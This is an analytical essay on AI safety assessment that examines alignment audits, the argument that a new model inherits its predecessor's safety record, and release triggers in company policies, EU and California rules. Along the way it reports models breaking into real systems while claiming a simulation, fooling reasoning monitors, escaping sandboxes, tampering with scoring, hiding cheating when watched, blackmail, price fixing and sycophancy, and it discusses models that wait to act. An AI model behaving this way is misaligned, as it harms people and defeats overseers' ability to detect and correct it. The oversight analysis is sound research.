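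The best evidence about the catch rate comes from exercises in which researchers deliberately make a model misbehave and see whether auditors notice. Anthropic's automated audit identified 7 of 10 models that researchers had told to show odd behaviours, and it rated all four models from another experiment as less aligned than the ordinary versions. A person working with an automated auditor found all three models that researchers had trained to sabotage the company. The results are encouraging, but the models were weaker than Opus 4.6, and researchers worked hard to hide the bad trait in only one exercise. Anthropic had not fully repeated the exercises on its most capable models. The evidence that a fresh assessment works therefore comes partly from earlier models, and it is least certain for the models most able to hide something.

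Outside reviewers have had similar doubts. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, METR answered "Uncertain" when asked whether it agreed that Opus 4.6 could not hide misaligned goals, and its main concern was evaluation awareness. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz thinks that a misaligned model could pass all of Anthropic's tests with fairly simple strategies if it settled on them during training without anyone noticing. He was nevertheless confident that Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview correctly.

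Anthropic's best defence is that it combines tests with interpretability work, observations of real use and experience with previous models. Combining them helps only if they can fail independently. A model that hid a goal well enough to pass the tests might also behave well in ordinary use, and experience with previous models may not apply to the new one.

Redwood's argument applies much less to ordinary faults. A model that carelessly deletes files isn't trying to hide it, so a new test with enough realistic tasks can measure how often it happens. But testers can't fully establish that a new model has no hidden goals, and they can't safely assume it from evidence about an older model. An assessor should report that testers found no sign of hidden goals, and estimate how likely they were to find them if the model had any. The decision to release the model should not depend on it having none.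 The developer therefore needs protections that would limit the harm if the model did have hidden goals, and has to test those protections against the new model's abilities.

Redwood relies on the reasonable expectation that a model of limited ability is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. This expectation also becomes harder to support over time, because developers establish a model's limits with capability tests, and many of those have saturated. The less sure developers are of the limits, the more they will have to rely on alignment assessments, which they have not needed much until now.

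Bad test results remain useful evidence even when good results no longer are. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) simulated UK AISI's July incident, in which a model being tested targeted a real developer. In the simulation, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The paper recommends that testers treat misbehaviour as important evidence of a fault even if the model's reasoning shows that it thought the situation was simulated.

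## Judging the argument that a new model resembles its predecessors

Tests cannot rule out that a new model has hidden goals, so developers also rely on their experience with earlier models. The continuity argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The developer built its earlier models in much the same way as the new one.
2. If the earlier models had held dangerous goals, someone would have noticed signs of them.
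3. Nobody has noticed any such signs.
4. The new model therefore probably has no dangerous goals either.

Earlier models' clean safety record supports the argument only if people could have detected problems in those models and the new model is similar to them. The record is poor evidence about a new model whose training was very different.

Suppose an assessor initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the developer's training produces a model with dangerous goals. An earlier model has shown no sign of such goals. If the new model is similar, it has dangerous goals only if the earlier one does. If it is not similar, the chance goes back to 10%. The table shows the chance that the new model has dangerous goals.

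| Chance that people would have noticed signs in the earlier model | New model is 90% likely to be similar | New model is 50% likely to be similar |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.0% | 5.5% |
| 50% | 5.7% | 7.6% |
| 10% | 9.2% | 9.5% |

The clean record lowers the risk from 10% to 2% only if the assessor is confident that the models are similar and that people would have noticed the signs. If people had only a 10% chance of noticing them, the record barely lowers the risk, however similar the models are.

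Adding more earlier models may strengthen the argument less than it seems. Suppose three models shared the same dangerous goals, and people had an independent 50% chance of noticing them in each. The chance of missing them in all three would be 12.5%. But if any gap in monitoring that hid the signs in one model also hid them in the other two, the chance would still be 50%.

### How Anthropic has used the argument

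Anthropic's 2025 report on Opus 4 compares the model with its immediate predecessor, Sonnet 3.7, in an appendix. Anthropic judged that the two differed moderately, but not enough to make their abilities or style of reasoning dramatically different. The public version leaves out the estimate of how much the effective computing power behind the model had grown, so only the reviewers could check Anthropic's judgement against that estimate.

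Sonnet 3.7 had been very widely used, and researchers inside and outside Anthropic had spent at least several person-years looking for dangerous goals in it without finding any serious attempt at sabotage. Anthropic took partial reassurance from this on four points. Sonnet 3.7 was bad at subtle scheming even when testers tried to bring it out, so Opus 4 was unlikely to scheme well enough to get past every test. Earlier models had behaved in real use much as they had in testing. Sonnet 3.7 probably did not hide coded steps in its written reasoning. It had also behaved well enough in use for Anthropic to trust it as a grader.

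Anthropic used similar reasoning to argue that Opus 4 was not pretending to be unreliable. The model's mistakes on long tasks fit a trend of slow improvement. If it had been faking them, Claude models would have had to go very quickly from being truly unreliable to being both reliable and able to hide that reliability.

The two models still differed in ways that nobody could have predicted from Sonnet 3.7's record. In extreme test scenarios, Opus 4 resorted to actions such as blackmail more often than earlier models had. But it was easier to catch when testers gave it a secret task and let it write out its reasoning, because it could not avoid mentioning the task, while Sonnet 3.7 sometimes could.

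In February 2026, Anthropic applied the argument to Opus 4.6, with Opus 4.5 as the predecessor. It thought the changes in scale and training were unlikely to have made the new model's alignment dramatically different, and that its tests would probably have caught a smaller decline. The second claim depends on the tests of Opus 4.6, so the reasoning is only partly a continuity argument. Anthropic also dropped the point about coded reasoning from its list and relied on direct tests of Opus 4.6 instead.

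Anthropic stated the argument's limits most clearly in its February report. It called the argument "not a fully general form of argument" and said that nobody could use it to claim in advance that all future models would be safe. The argument requires the developer to have experience with an earlier model that had similar training and was not dramatically less capable. People must also have observed that model's behavior well, actively searched for problems, and found no significant warning signs. Even then, someone could change the new model's goals by tampering with its training data.

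The next model, Mythos Preview, was a larger step up from Opus 4.6 than earlier models had been from their predecessors. According to its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic therefore gave the argument less weight in April, but still considered it valid because it thought the parts of development that matter most for alignment provided enough continuity. Anthropic redacted some of the supporting detail.

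Anthropic reasonably gave the argument less weight, but did not say how large a capability gap would make it unusable. In February, it had required a predecessor that was not "dramatically less capable". Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes the step to Mythos Preview as worth several release cycles. An assessor could settle such cases more easily with a limit set in advance, like the limits on training increases in the Opus 4 report.

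By August, Anthropic had made the argument a numbered claim about Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2. It reasoned that it had trained its earlier models in similar ways, would have detected severe misalignment across many situations, and had seen none. Model 2 was only somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, a smaller gap than before.

In the August version, Anthropic also says that detection depends on the assumption that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this assumption were false, and Mowshowitz agrees.

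### How similar the training was

Anthropic's methods changed considerably during 2026. Much of a model's later training takes place in environments, which are scored practice tasks. Some have flaws that let a model score highly by cheating, and a model that learns to cheat there may misbehave elsewhere.

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), by the spring the company was creating environments faster than it could check them. It had also accidentally trained some models on their written reasoning, which might teach a model to hide its thinking. In April, it stopped all changes to its environments for about a month and rebuilt the system. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems and restored those environments only after fixing them.

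These changes probably made later models safer, but they also mean that the safety record of a model trained before April reflects a somewhat different training process. A developer can argue that a new model is safe because its training was the same as its predecessors' or because it was better, but each improvement slightly weakens the argument from similarity.

Anthropic has not yet studied one incident involving an early version of Opus 4.6 as closely as three others. Anthropic says this is because it found the incident later and because the model's training used a "significantly different environment mix". The difference in training is a fair reason to study the newer models first. But if it makes an old incident less relevant to current models, it also makes the good parts of Opus 4.6's record less relevant.

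An experiment Anthropic described in August shows how much the choice of training environments can matter. Researchers further trained an Opus-class model on 80 real environments that were open to cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own scoring. The original model and several of Anthropic's public models did not go nearly as far. An assessor who knows only that two models had the same kind of training would miss a difference like this.

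### Experiments on weaker models

Anthropic also relies on experiments in which researchers deliberately produce misaligned models. By February, these had suggested that small changes to its normal training do not easily create a model with consistent, well-hidden bad goals. One of the misaligned models misbehaved only in some settings. Models trained to lie about certain subjects usually admitted it when pressed. In another experiment, researchers used heavy-handed training to give a model a hidden objective, then needed a lot more training to stop it from revealing it.

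Most of these experiments used models between Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4. In February, Anthropic noted that Opus 4.6 was more capable and coherent than those models, but still counted the results as some evidence about Opus 4.6. In April, Anthropic said the much larger difference between the tested models and Mythos Preview "significantly limits our confidence" that the results would apply to Mythos Preview.

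The results support two separate conclusions, that ordinary training rarely produces consistent bad goals and that such goals would be easy to spot. The second is less likely to hold for a more capable model, because hiding a goal takes skill.

The August risk report already provides some evidence of this. It includes an experiment in which researchers trained an early version of Opus 4.8 to pursue high scores. As Mowshowitz describes it, the model often tried to hide its cheating when told that someone would check for it, and cheated much less when told that the task was a test for cheating. When nothing in the task suggested a score or a grader, it still seemed fairly well aligned. Auditors would find this model harder to catch than one that confesses when pressed.

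### Older models as graders

Developers need models to help assess other models because there are too many transcripts for people to read. In 2025, Anthropic used Sonnet 3.7 to run and grade parts of the audit of Opus 4. For Opus 4.6, it used Opus 4.5 and earlier models. By August 2026, monitors based on Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 were checking how staff used newer models inside the company.

Using an earlier model to grade its successor is another way of depending on earlier models, since a grader with bad goals could approve a successor that shares them. Anthropic trusted Opus 4.5 as a grader mainly because people had spent dozens of hours reviewing its grading. Its good behaviour in real use was further evidence that it was not deliberately sabotaging the results.

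A grader can also make an honest mistake. Anthropic later tested its new monitors on three of the incidents from its cybersecurity tests and found that those that read a model's reasoning would have missed the one involving Mythos 5. The model had argued that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitors accepted this and concluded that nobody was being harmed. A grader with a good record on earlier models may still be misled by a more persuasive one.

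If each model generation helps to approve the next, later models can inherit the same blind spot. People can prevent this by reading transcripts themselves, as long as they choose some at random, because the model grading the transcripts won't flag the problems it misses.

### Whether anyone would have noticed

In February, Anthropic had several reasons to think it would notice a dangerous model. Its staff and users reported odd behaviour, and by its estimate the equivalent of dozens of full-time researchers were studying its models at any time. Problems that appeared in real use had generally appeared in testing first. The closest to an exception was Opus 4.5 sometimes refusing to help with AI safety research, which Anthropic missed but UK AISI found before the release.

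Some of this oversight was limited. An automated supervisor of Anthropic's internal coding work raised about 10,000 alarms a week. Other models filtered and summarised the alarms, and a researcher read about 20 full transcripts a week. Anthropic had not measured how well its follow-up investigations would catch a misaligned model. It also did not monitor how government customers used the version of Claude for classified work, one of the places where sabotage could matter most.

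Four incidents in Anthropic's own cybersecurity tests showed the limits of this oversight. One outside partner had built all four tests, and in each the prompt wrongly stated that the model had no internet access. In UK AISI's separate incident with Mythos 5, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found the first three of its own incidents, which it announced on 30 July.

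In August, while collecting records for an independent investigation by METR, Anthropic found more transcripts from tests with internet access that the earlier search had missed. These contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to real systems.

The January incident therefore happened before Anthropic published its February report on the finished Opus 4.6. Anthropic wrote there that its security monitoring had detected no incident that could conceivably involve an AI pursuing a seriously misaligned goal. This may well have been true, because nobody had found the January incident yet and it may not fit that description. But nobody noticed for about seven months that a model had broken into real systems. Anthropic usually releases a successor much sooner than that, and at that point the older model's record may show no problems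 only because nobody has found them yet.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

This is good evidence that such incidents were rare. However, the search found all four known incidents, which is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a search that catches only about 47% of such incidents. It also looked for signs of internet access, so it would probably have missed a model that subtly distorted research results inside the company. The reviewer was Claude, so trusting the result partly requires trusting an Anthropic model as a grader.

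The four incidents involved four different models, and the same gap in monitoring hid them all. Anthropic says its monitoring work had missed evaluations, especially those run by other organisations. An assessor who had counted these models' apparently clean records as four separate pieces of evidence would have been far too confident.

Mowshowitz objects, "Are you sure you would notice?" He thinks people would probably know about misalignment that affected a model's behaviour almost everywhere, but he mainly doubts the inference from what Anthropic has seen to what it would have seen.

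### How Anthropic changed its reading of the record

Anthropic also changed its mind about what the incidents meant. On 30 July, it described them as closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly described the systems they attacked as part of a simulation. After further study, it concluded that the models' reasoning was biased and that they had pursued their tasks recklessly. Mythos 5 was the most worrying case. When researchers replayed parts of the incident with clearer evidence that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

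Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to hide what they had done. The incidents are therefore not examples of the hidden goals that the continuity argument is meant to rule out. But Anthropic said its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

Anthropic had already described milder forms of both problems in its system cards. Mythos Preview had searched for login details it had no right to use, and Fable 5 had talked itself into fixing prices in a business simulation after calling the practice unethical. These findings were a fairly good guide to the kind of misbehaviour in the incidents, but a poor one to how serious it could be.

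The table shows how Anthropic's overall rating of misalignment risk changed over this period. The name and exact scope of the risk varied slightly between documents.

| Date | Main models assessed | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Opus 4 | Very low but not negligible |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
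| June 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Very low |
| July 2026 | Opus 5 | Very low |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |

The system card gave the June rating as "low" in its summary and "very low" in its main text, until Anthropic corrected the summary on 25 June. In August, Anthropic raised the rating to "low" because of the recent cybersecurity incidents, Axios reported. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but it had become less certain. Mowshowitz is inclined to call the risk medium. He also points out that the levels aren't strictly defined, which makes it hard to say how much evidence should move a model from one to the next.

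The rise also cast doubt on the July rating of Opus 5, which relied partly on a comparison with Fable 5, the same underlying model as Mythos 5. Fable 5 was now a less reassuring model to compare with, although the comparison seems to have held up. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

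A separate correction in August concerned the risk that someone would use Claude to make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic uses filters to block such help. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in this filtering from May 2025 to April 2026. In February, while the gap was still open, Anthropic rated the risk "very low but not negligible". After disclosing the gap, it changed the February rating to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's report. The models' capabilities had not changed, but Anthropic had been wrong about which protections were running. An assessor who starts from an old rating should check whether the developer has since revised it, and why.

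### A model that waits

The hardest case for the argument is a model that has dangerous goals but does not act on them because it might be caught. Its record would be clean until it acted. Anthropic has discussed this possibility in each of its reports since the one on Opus 4.

In February, Anthropic thought it very unlikely that models no more capable than those of the time would behave this way without earlier failures that gave warning. To do so, a model would need to understand its situation very well and never slip. If the ability to hide things develops gradually, some models should try it and do it badly before any model does it well.

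Mowshowitz doubts that the change will be gradual. In his view, a capable model attempts a risky strategy only if it might work and is worth the risk, while a less capable one may try it because it does not realise that it will fail. As models improve, they might therefore stop making clumsy attempts some time before they start making successful ones. He argues that people often act like this too when they have only one chance and would lose everything if they failed.

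The evidence so far fits Anthropic's view somewhat better. Earlier versions of Mythos Preview hid their actions in rare cases, and Anthropic noticed. Anthropic did not think this pointed to dangerous goals, since the models were trying to finish their tasks. But clumsy concealment is the sort of failure Anthropic expected to see first. If such cases became rarer as models grew more capable, an assessor could not tell from that alone whether the models had become more honest or better at hiding their actions.

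Rising capability also makes it harder to choose a useful predecessor. A clean record is most informative for a model that is too weak to hide its goals. Once a model may be strong enough to do so, its record adds little, and the assessor has to rely on the last model that was too weak to hide them. Each new release is less similar to that model than the previous release was, so the argument weakens even if every model behaves perfectly. In the earlier table, this is a move from the top left towards either the right or the bottom.

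### The case for keeping the argument

Anthropic uses the argument from continuity as a developer should, and does not rely on it alone. In February, it combined the argument with an alignment assessment and evidence that Opus 4.6 could not have hidden dangerous goals from that assessment, and said that none of the three was enough by itself. It also stated the argument's limits before critics did, and gave the argument less weight when the gap in capability between the new model and its predecessors grew.

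These kinds of evidence can still fail together if models can hide what they are doing. An assessor should therefore pay most attention to direct tests of that ability, such as tests of whether a model can reason without writing its reasoning down or carry out a secret task without a monitor noticing.

Ignoring similarity would also be a mistake. In the comparison of nine product families described earlier, the three with the lowest violation rates kept their order from one generation to the next. If a developer changes little between two releases, an assessor who treats the second as a complete unknown ignores useful evidence. The mistake is more serious when a fault has been found in one model, because that is a good reason to look for the same fault in related models.

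Continuity with earlier models is strongest as evidence against misalignment that would show up across many ordinary tasks, because millions of people would have had a chance to see it in those models. It is much weaker evidence against misbehaviour that appears only in rare situations, and Anthropic also expresses less confidence about such misbehaviour in its August report. It provides almost no evidence about situations that no earlier model has been in.

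Anthropic is the main example here because it sets out the argument in numbered claims that outsiders can examine. Any developer that releases a model after a few weeks of testing probably makes a similar assumption, written down or not. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both found recent models harder to monitor, so the detection premise is harder to defend at other developers too.

A developer can make the argument easier to judge by naming the predecessor, listing what changed in training, and saying what signs it would expect to see if the predecessor had dangerous goals, where they would appear and how soon someone would notice. It can test how soon by planting staged examples of misbehaviour in its logs, including logs of tests run by outside partners. If nobody finds the examples within two months, then two months of use without a reported problem is only weak evidence that the predecessor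 is safe.

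## Deciding what to test again and how to release

A developer with two months between releases can't repeat every test, but a new model's resemblance to an earlier one doesn't justify skipping them all. Laws and company policies therefore set triggers that require a new assessment. A trigger may depend on how much the model has changed, how closely it resembles one already assessed, or how much time has passed.

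### Triggers based on the amount of change

The best-known rule of this kind, from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), is no longer in force. The policy set out how the company managed catastrophic risks, and it required a full assessment of any model that was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one. This meant either a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and better prompting. Effective compute counts better training methods as extra computation, so a model has four times as much if it performs as well as its predecessor would have with four times the training compute. Below both limits, Anthropic did not have to do further testing, though the official in charge of the policy could still order it.

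The six-month limit probably mattered more than the fourfold limit on effective compute. Anthropic's current policy gives an example in which effective compute grows ninefold in a year. At that rate, it would quadruple in about 7.6 months, so the six-month limit would come first.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is written for an imaginary developer and is not a recommendation. It includes lighter tests at every doubling of effective compute, after each phase of later training, before new teams get access, and before the model gets new tools. The last three triggers are useful because a model can gain a web browser, or lose some of its caution, with no change in effective compute.

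In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, Google DeepMind also set numerical intervals. It aimed to test its models at every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Under the September 2025 version, which leaves more to the company's judgement, it assesses a new frontier model before the first external release, and assesses later versions if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better.

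OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company can now release better models more often, so it needs automated tests that keep up and "periodic deeper dives" to check that those tests are still valid. The policy also applies to small updates whose capabilities rise unexpectedly, but OpenAI has to test an update to find out whether they have.

In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets new legal requirements. Under the framework, OpenAI runs automated tests before deployment, with pass levels set in advance. A low score can help rule out a dangerous capability, while a high score leads the company to gather further evidence, such as the results of attacks by human experts, before making an overall judgement. OpenAI treats what testers get a model to do in one round as a lower bound on what it can do. It also records foreseeable conditions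 under which its justification might no longer hold, much as Anthropic did for Opus 4.

Under the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic now publishes its main assessment, a risk report, every three to six months rather than with each new model. If, between reports, it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has publicly analysed, it also publishes an analysis of how the new model changes the earlier conclusions. For a model used only inside the company, it has 30 days to do this after deciding that the model's risks significantly exceed those it has already analysed.

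This gives staff time for a deeper assessment than they could manage at every release. But an analysis in a system card counts as a public analysis, so the point of comparison can move up with each new model. If each model is only a modest improvement, none might count as "significantly more capable" than everything before it. The regular risk report would then be the main protection, and several models can come out before the next report.

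### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" models

The European Union has the most detailed rule based on similarity. It is part of a code of practice that developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), by a former vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted the code, reproduces the full text.

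The developer first needs a "safe reference model". This is either a model that went on sale before the Code's safety chapter came out in July 2025, or one that has been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and a report to the EU's AI Office. The developer must know the reference model well and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. It can then treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk on three conditions:

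1. The developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause that kind of harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin, on quick tests of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk. The developer may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
3. The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could materially raise the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk has risen.

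The developer must allow a safety margin for uncertainty and justify its decision to the AI Office. It can then skip the testing by independent outside evaluators that the Code otherwise requires for each risk, and it does not have to give outside evaluators free access to the model after release to study that risk. If the new model qualifies for every risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly update of its report.

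The rule sensibly treats each risk separately, so a model can qualify for biological risks but not for cyberattacks. It also gives the developer six months to find a new reference model or complete the work it left out if the old one loses its status. This could happen if, for example, an incident showed that the old model's risks were unacceptable after all.

The second condition is hard to apply. Opus 5, for example, scored slightly higher than Mythos 5 on the virology test mentioned earlier. To use Mythos 5 as the reference, a developer would have to argue that the difference was negligible or did not matter. Equal scores on a saturated test are also weak evidence that two models are equally capable. The third condition depends partly on known differences, so a developer that examines propensities less closely will have fewer to report.

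The waiver is most worrying where it removes outside testing. The developer decides whether its own model qualifies, and it no longer has to invite the outside evaluators, who are best placed to find a mistake in that decision. A cautious developer could use the waiver to shorten its own tests and still pay for a brief outside check.

Apart from this rule, the Code requires a developer to update its report if something has materially undermined its argument that the risks are acceptable. Examples include further training, new tools, a serious incident with a similar model, and a discovery that the original tests were misleading. If the developer makes the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before customers get the changed model.

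### Triggers based on release dates and the calendar

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) takes a simpler approach. Developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" (quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The governor approved the law on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

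The law does not define "substantially modified". When Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards, the model's weights did not have to change. It is debatable whether such a change substantially modifies the model, but the change clearly matters to anyone relying on the old safeguard tests.

Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It must cover how the company reviews its risk assessments and protections when it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally" (Mayer Brown, 2025). The company must review the framework at least once a year (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53*, 2025). This review covers the company's method, and a developer working at Anthropic's 2026 pace would release about a dozen models between annual reviews.

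The EU Code requires developers to send the AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. A model is exempt if it has not changed, if a more capable one will go on sale within a month, or if it is similarly safe or safer for every risk.

A short interval between tests can lower their quality. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) says it finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, using the extra time to get better performance out of the model. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation". Several generations of models now appear within six months, so a calendar trigger works best as a backstop for changes that the other triggers miss.

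### How small declines add up

Suppose a developer lets each new model fail up to 10% more often than the one before. If the first model fails in 1% of tasks, the second can fail in 1.1% and the third in 1.21%. The tenth successor can fail about 2.6 times as often as the first model (1.1¹⁰), even though every release complied with the rule and nobody decided to accept an increase that large.

The individual steps are also very hard to detect. With two separate samples and the usual 5% significance level, testers would need about 160,000 tasks per model for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 1.1%. Detecting the full rise from 1% to 2.6% would take only about 1,100 tasks per model, but testers would have to compare the newest model with the first one.

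Anthropic's old fourfold rule guarded against small increases adding up unnoticed between full assessments because it compared each model with the last one fully assessed. The EU Code is less clear on this, since it does not expressly forbid a developer from using a model judged similarly safe to an earlier one as the reference for the next, and it allows the developer to disregard minor increases each time.

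### What happened with medical devices

US medical regulators have used similarity in this way since 1976. Under the 510(k) procedure, a manufacturer can sell many kinds of device without a full approval if it shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the device is substantially equivalent to one legally on sale, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the manufacturer must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and that the difference raises no new kind of safety question. The Therac-25 reached American hospitals through this procedure.

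A predicate may have reached the market by comparison with an older device, so the comparisons can form a long chain. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced the chain behind an artificial hip that its manufacturer, DePuy, recalled in 2010. The chain included 95 devices and spanned more than five decades. About 13% of patients with the implant had needed another operation within five years. Each comparison may have been reasonable by itself, but the procedure had not required a clinical trial of the combination that patients received.

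The first product in the chain may also lack good safety evidence. The first predicates were devices already on sale in 1976, and regulators had never assessed most of them for safety and effectiveness. A committee of the US Institute of Medicine concluded in 2011 that equivalence to them could not show that a new device was safe, and recommended replacing the procedure. The EU Code has a similar gap, because a model that was on sale before July 2025 can serve as a reference if the developer knows it well and has no reason to doubt it.

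There is still a good argument for the procedure. Thousands of devices a year differ little from their predicates, and a full trial of each would delay useful products and take experts away from riskier ones. But the hip implant shows the danger of repeatedly clearing devices by comparison with earlier ones without assessing the finished product afresh.

#### Approving changes in advance

The FDA has an alternative for devices that learn. Since the end of 2022, US law has let a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and the benefits and risks of each. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. Any other significant change still needs a new application.

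For example, the maker of software that detects strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from more types of scanner. The plan could allow an update only if the software still found at least 90% of the strokes in a fixed set of scans. The law also limits drift by requiring that any later device using this one as its predicate be compared with the version the FDA originally authorised, not a version updated under the plan.

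A plan like this would suit parts of an AI product. A developer could agree in advance that it may update a filter every week, provided each new version misses no more dangerous requests than the original on both a private set of attacks and a fresh one. The plan would not work for a whole new model, because the developer cannot list what further training will change. Unlike stroke software, a general model has no single main output that people can measure.

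### Does a fixed reference model solve the problem?

A developer can keep small changes from adding up unnoticed by comparing every release with the same early model and setting one limit on the total change. When Anthropic released Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. Because the comparison point was fixed, small improvements over several releases could add up to trigger a report.

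The comparison becomes less useful as the reference model ages. The tests it took may be too easy for the new model, and the reference model may fail every task on a harder test. Linking the tests through the models in between, as described earlier, brings back some of the accumulated error. The developer also has to keep the reference model running with its original settings and tools.

An old reference can also set too low a standard. In 2018, the FDA reported that almost a fifth of 510(k) clearances relied on predicates more than ten years old, and it wanted manufacturers to use newer predicates. It was concerned that a device could match an outdated product while lacking modern safety features. Similarly, an AI developer that used only a model from 2024 as its reference could release a new model that had lost every safety improvement made since.

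A much stronger model can pose more risk than its predecessor even if both fail at the same rate, because each harmful answer can do more damage and people may use the new model ten times as much.

Comparing each release with a fixed reference model can reveal small changes that would otherwise add up unnoticed, but it cannot show that the total risk is acceptable. A developer should compare each release with both the previous model and a fixed one, and set an absolute limit on harm that stays the same when either comparison model is replaced. The developer should also repeat the full assessment from time to time, and choose a new fixed model only then.

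### Releasing in stages

Tests before release leave some questions that developers can answer only by observing real use. In a staged release, the developer gives a model to a small group, studies what happens, and widens access if the results are good enough. The EU Code lists staged release among its example safeguards, including giving vetted users access first and expanding access gradually based on monitoring.

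#### Review before internal use

A model can cause harm before release, because a developer's staff may let it write code, run experiments and work on its successor. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards against misalignment before the company uses a model with high cyber capability internally on a large scale.

Anthropic set aside 24 hours to review Mythos Preview before deploying it internally. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that, as an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

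The extra time could make rare misbehaviour much more likely to show up. Suppose testers and staff give a model 50,000 tasks a day, and it misbehaves seriously in one task out of 200,000. The chance that this happens at least once is 22% in a day and 97% in 14 days. But someone also has to notice it, so waiting helps only if people spend the time running tests and reading logs. The January incident with an early version of Opus 4.6 went unnoticed for about seven months.

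#### Limited and wider access

A stage of n tasks with no failures supports an upper limit of 3/n on the failure rate, as explained earlier. If the next stage has k times as many tasks, it could produce up to about 3k failures on average. A developer that expands use tenfold at each stage therefore has to be willing to accept up to about 30 failures on average in the next one, whether it is moving from 1,000 tasks to 10,000 or from a million to ten million. That might be acceptable if the failures are badly formatted documents, but not if they are leaked medical records.

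The users in an early stage should resemble those in the next. So after a stage with vetted users, a developer can give the model to a random 1% of customers, whose use provides a small sample of the wider operating profile.

Staged release reveals little about attackers who wait for open access, or about a model that behaves well until it has more power. It also doesn't let a developer withdraw a model whose weights anyone can download. For these risks, the developer needs strong evidence of safety before the first irreversible stage.

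#### Grounds for stopping

A release stage is a test only if some result would stop the release. The developer should write down that result beforehand, name the person who will act on it, and keep the old model ready to take over. For example, the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy required the company, for its stronger safeguards, to specify in advance what evidence would show that a system was operating within the accepted range of risk. If the company could not put adequate protection in place, it would replace the model with a less capable one.

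A specific person or group also needs to be responsible for the decision. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a group of internal safety leaders can recommend approval, further tests or stronger safeguards, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. If leaders also have a launch date to meet, a written stopping rule makes it harder for them to explain away a bad result.

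### An update that passed its checks

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, shows what can go wrong when a stopping rule covers the wrong things. The update, which reached users by 25 April, made the model excessively agreeable. It flattered people and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began replacing the update with an earlier version on 28 April, and the replacement took about a day.

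OpenAI explained the decision in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had done well in automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and it released the update based on the test results and the users' reactions.

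OpenAI did run a limited trial, but it measured users' approval, which could not reveal the model's sycophancy. People often like answers that agree with them, so sycophancy could raise approval. OpenAI thought part of the cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the influence of the signal that kept sycophancy in check. The trial therefore measured much the same thing that the training had rewarded.

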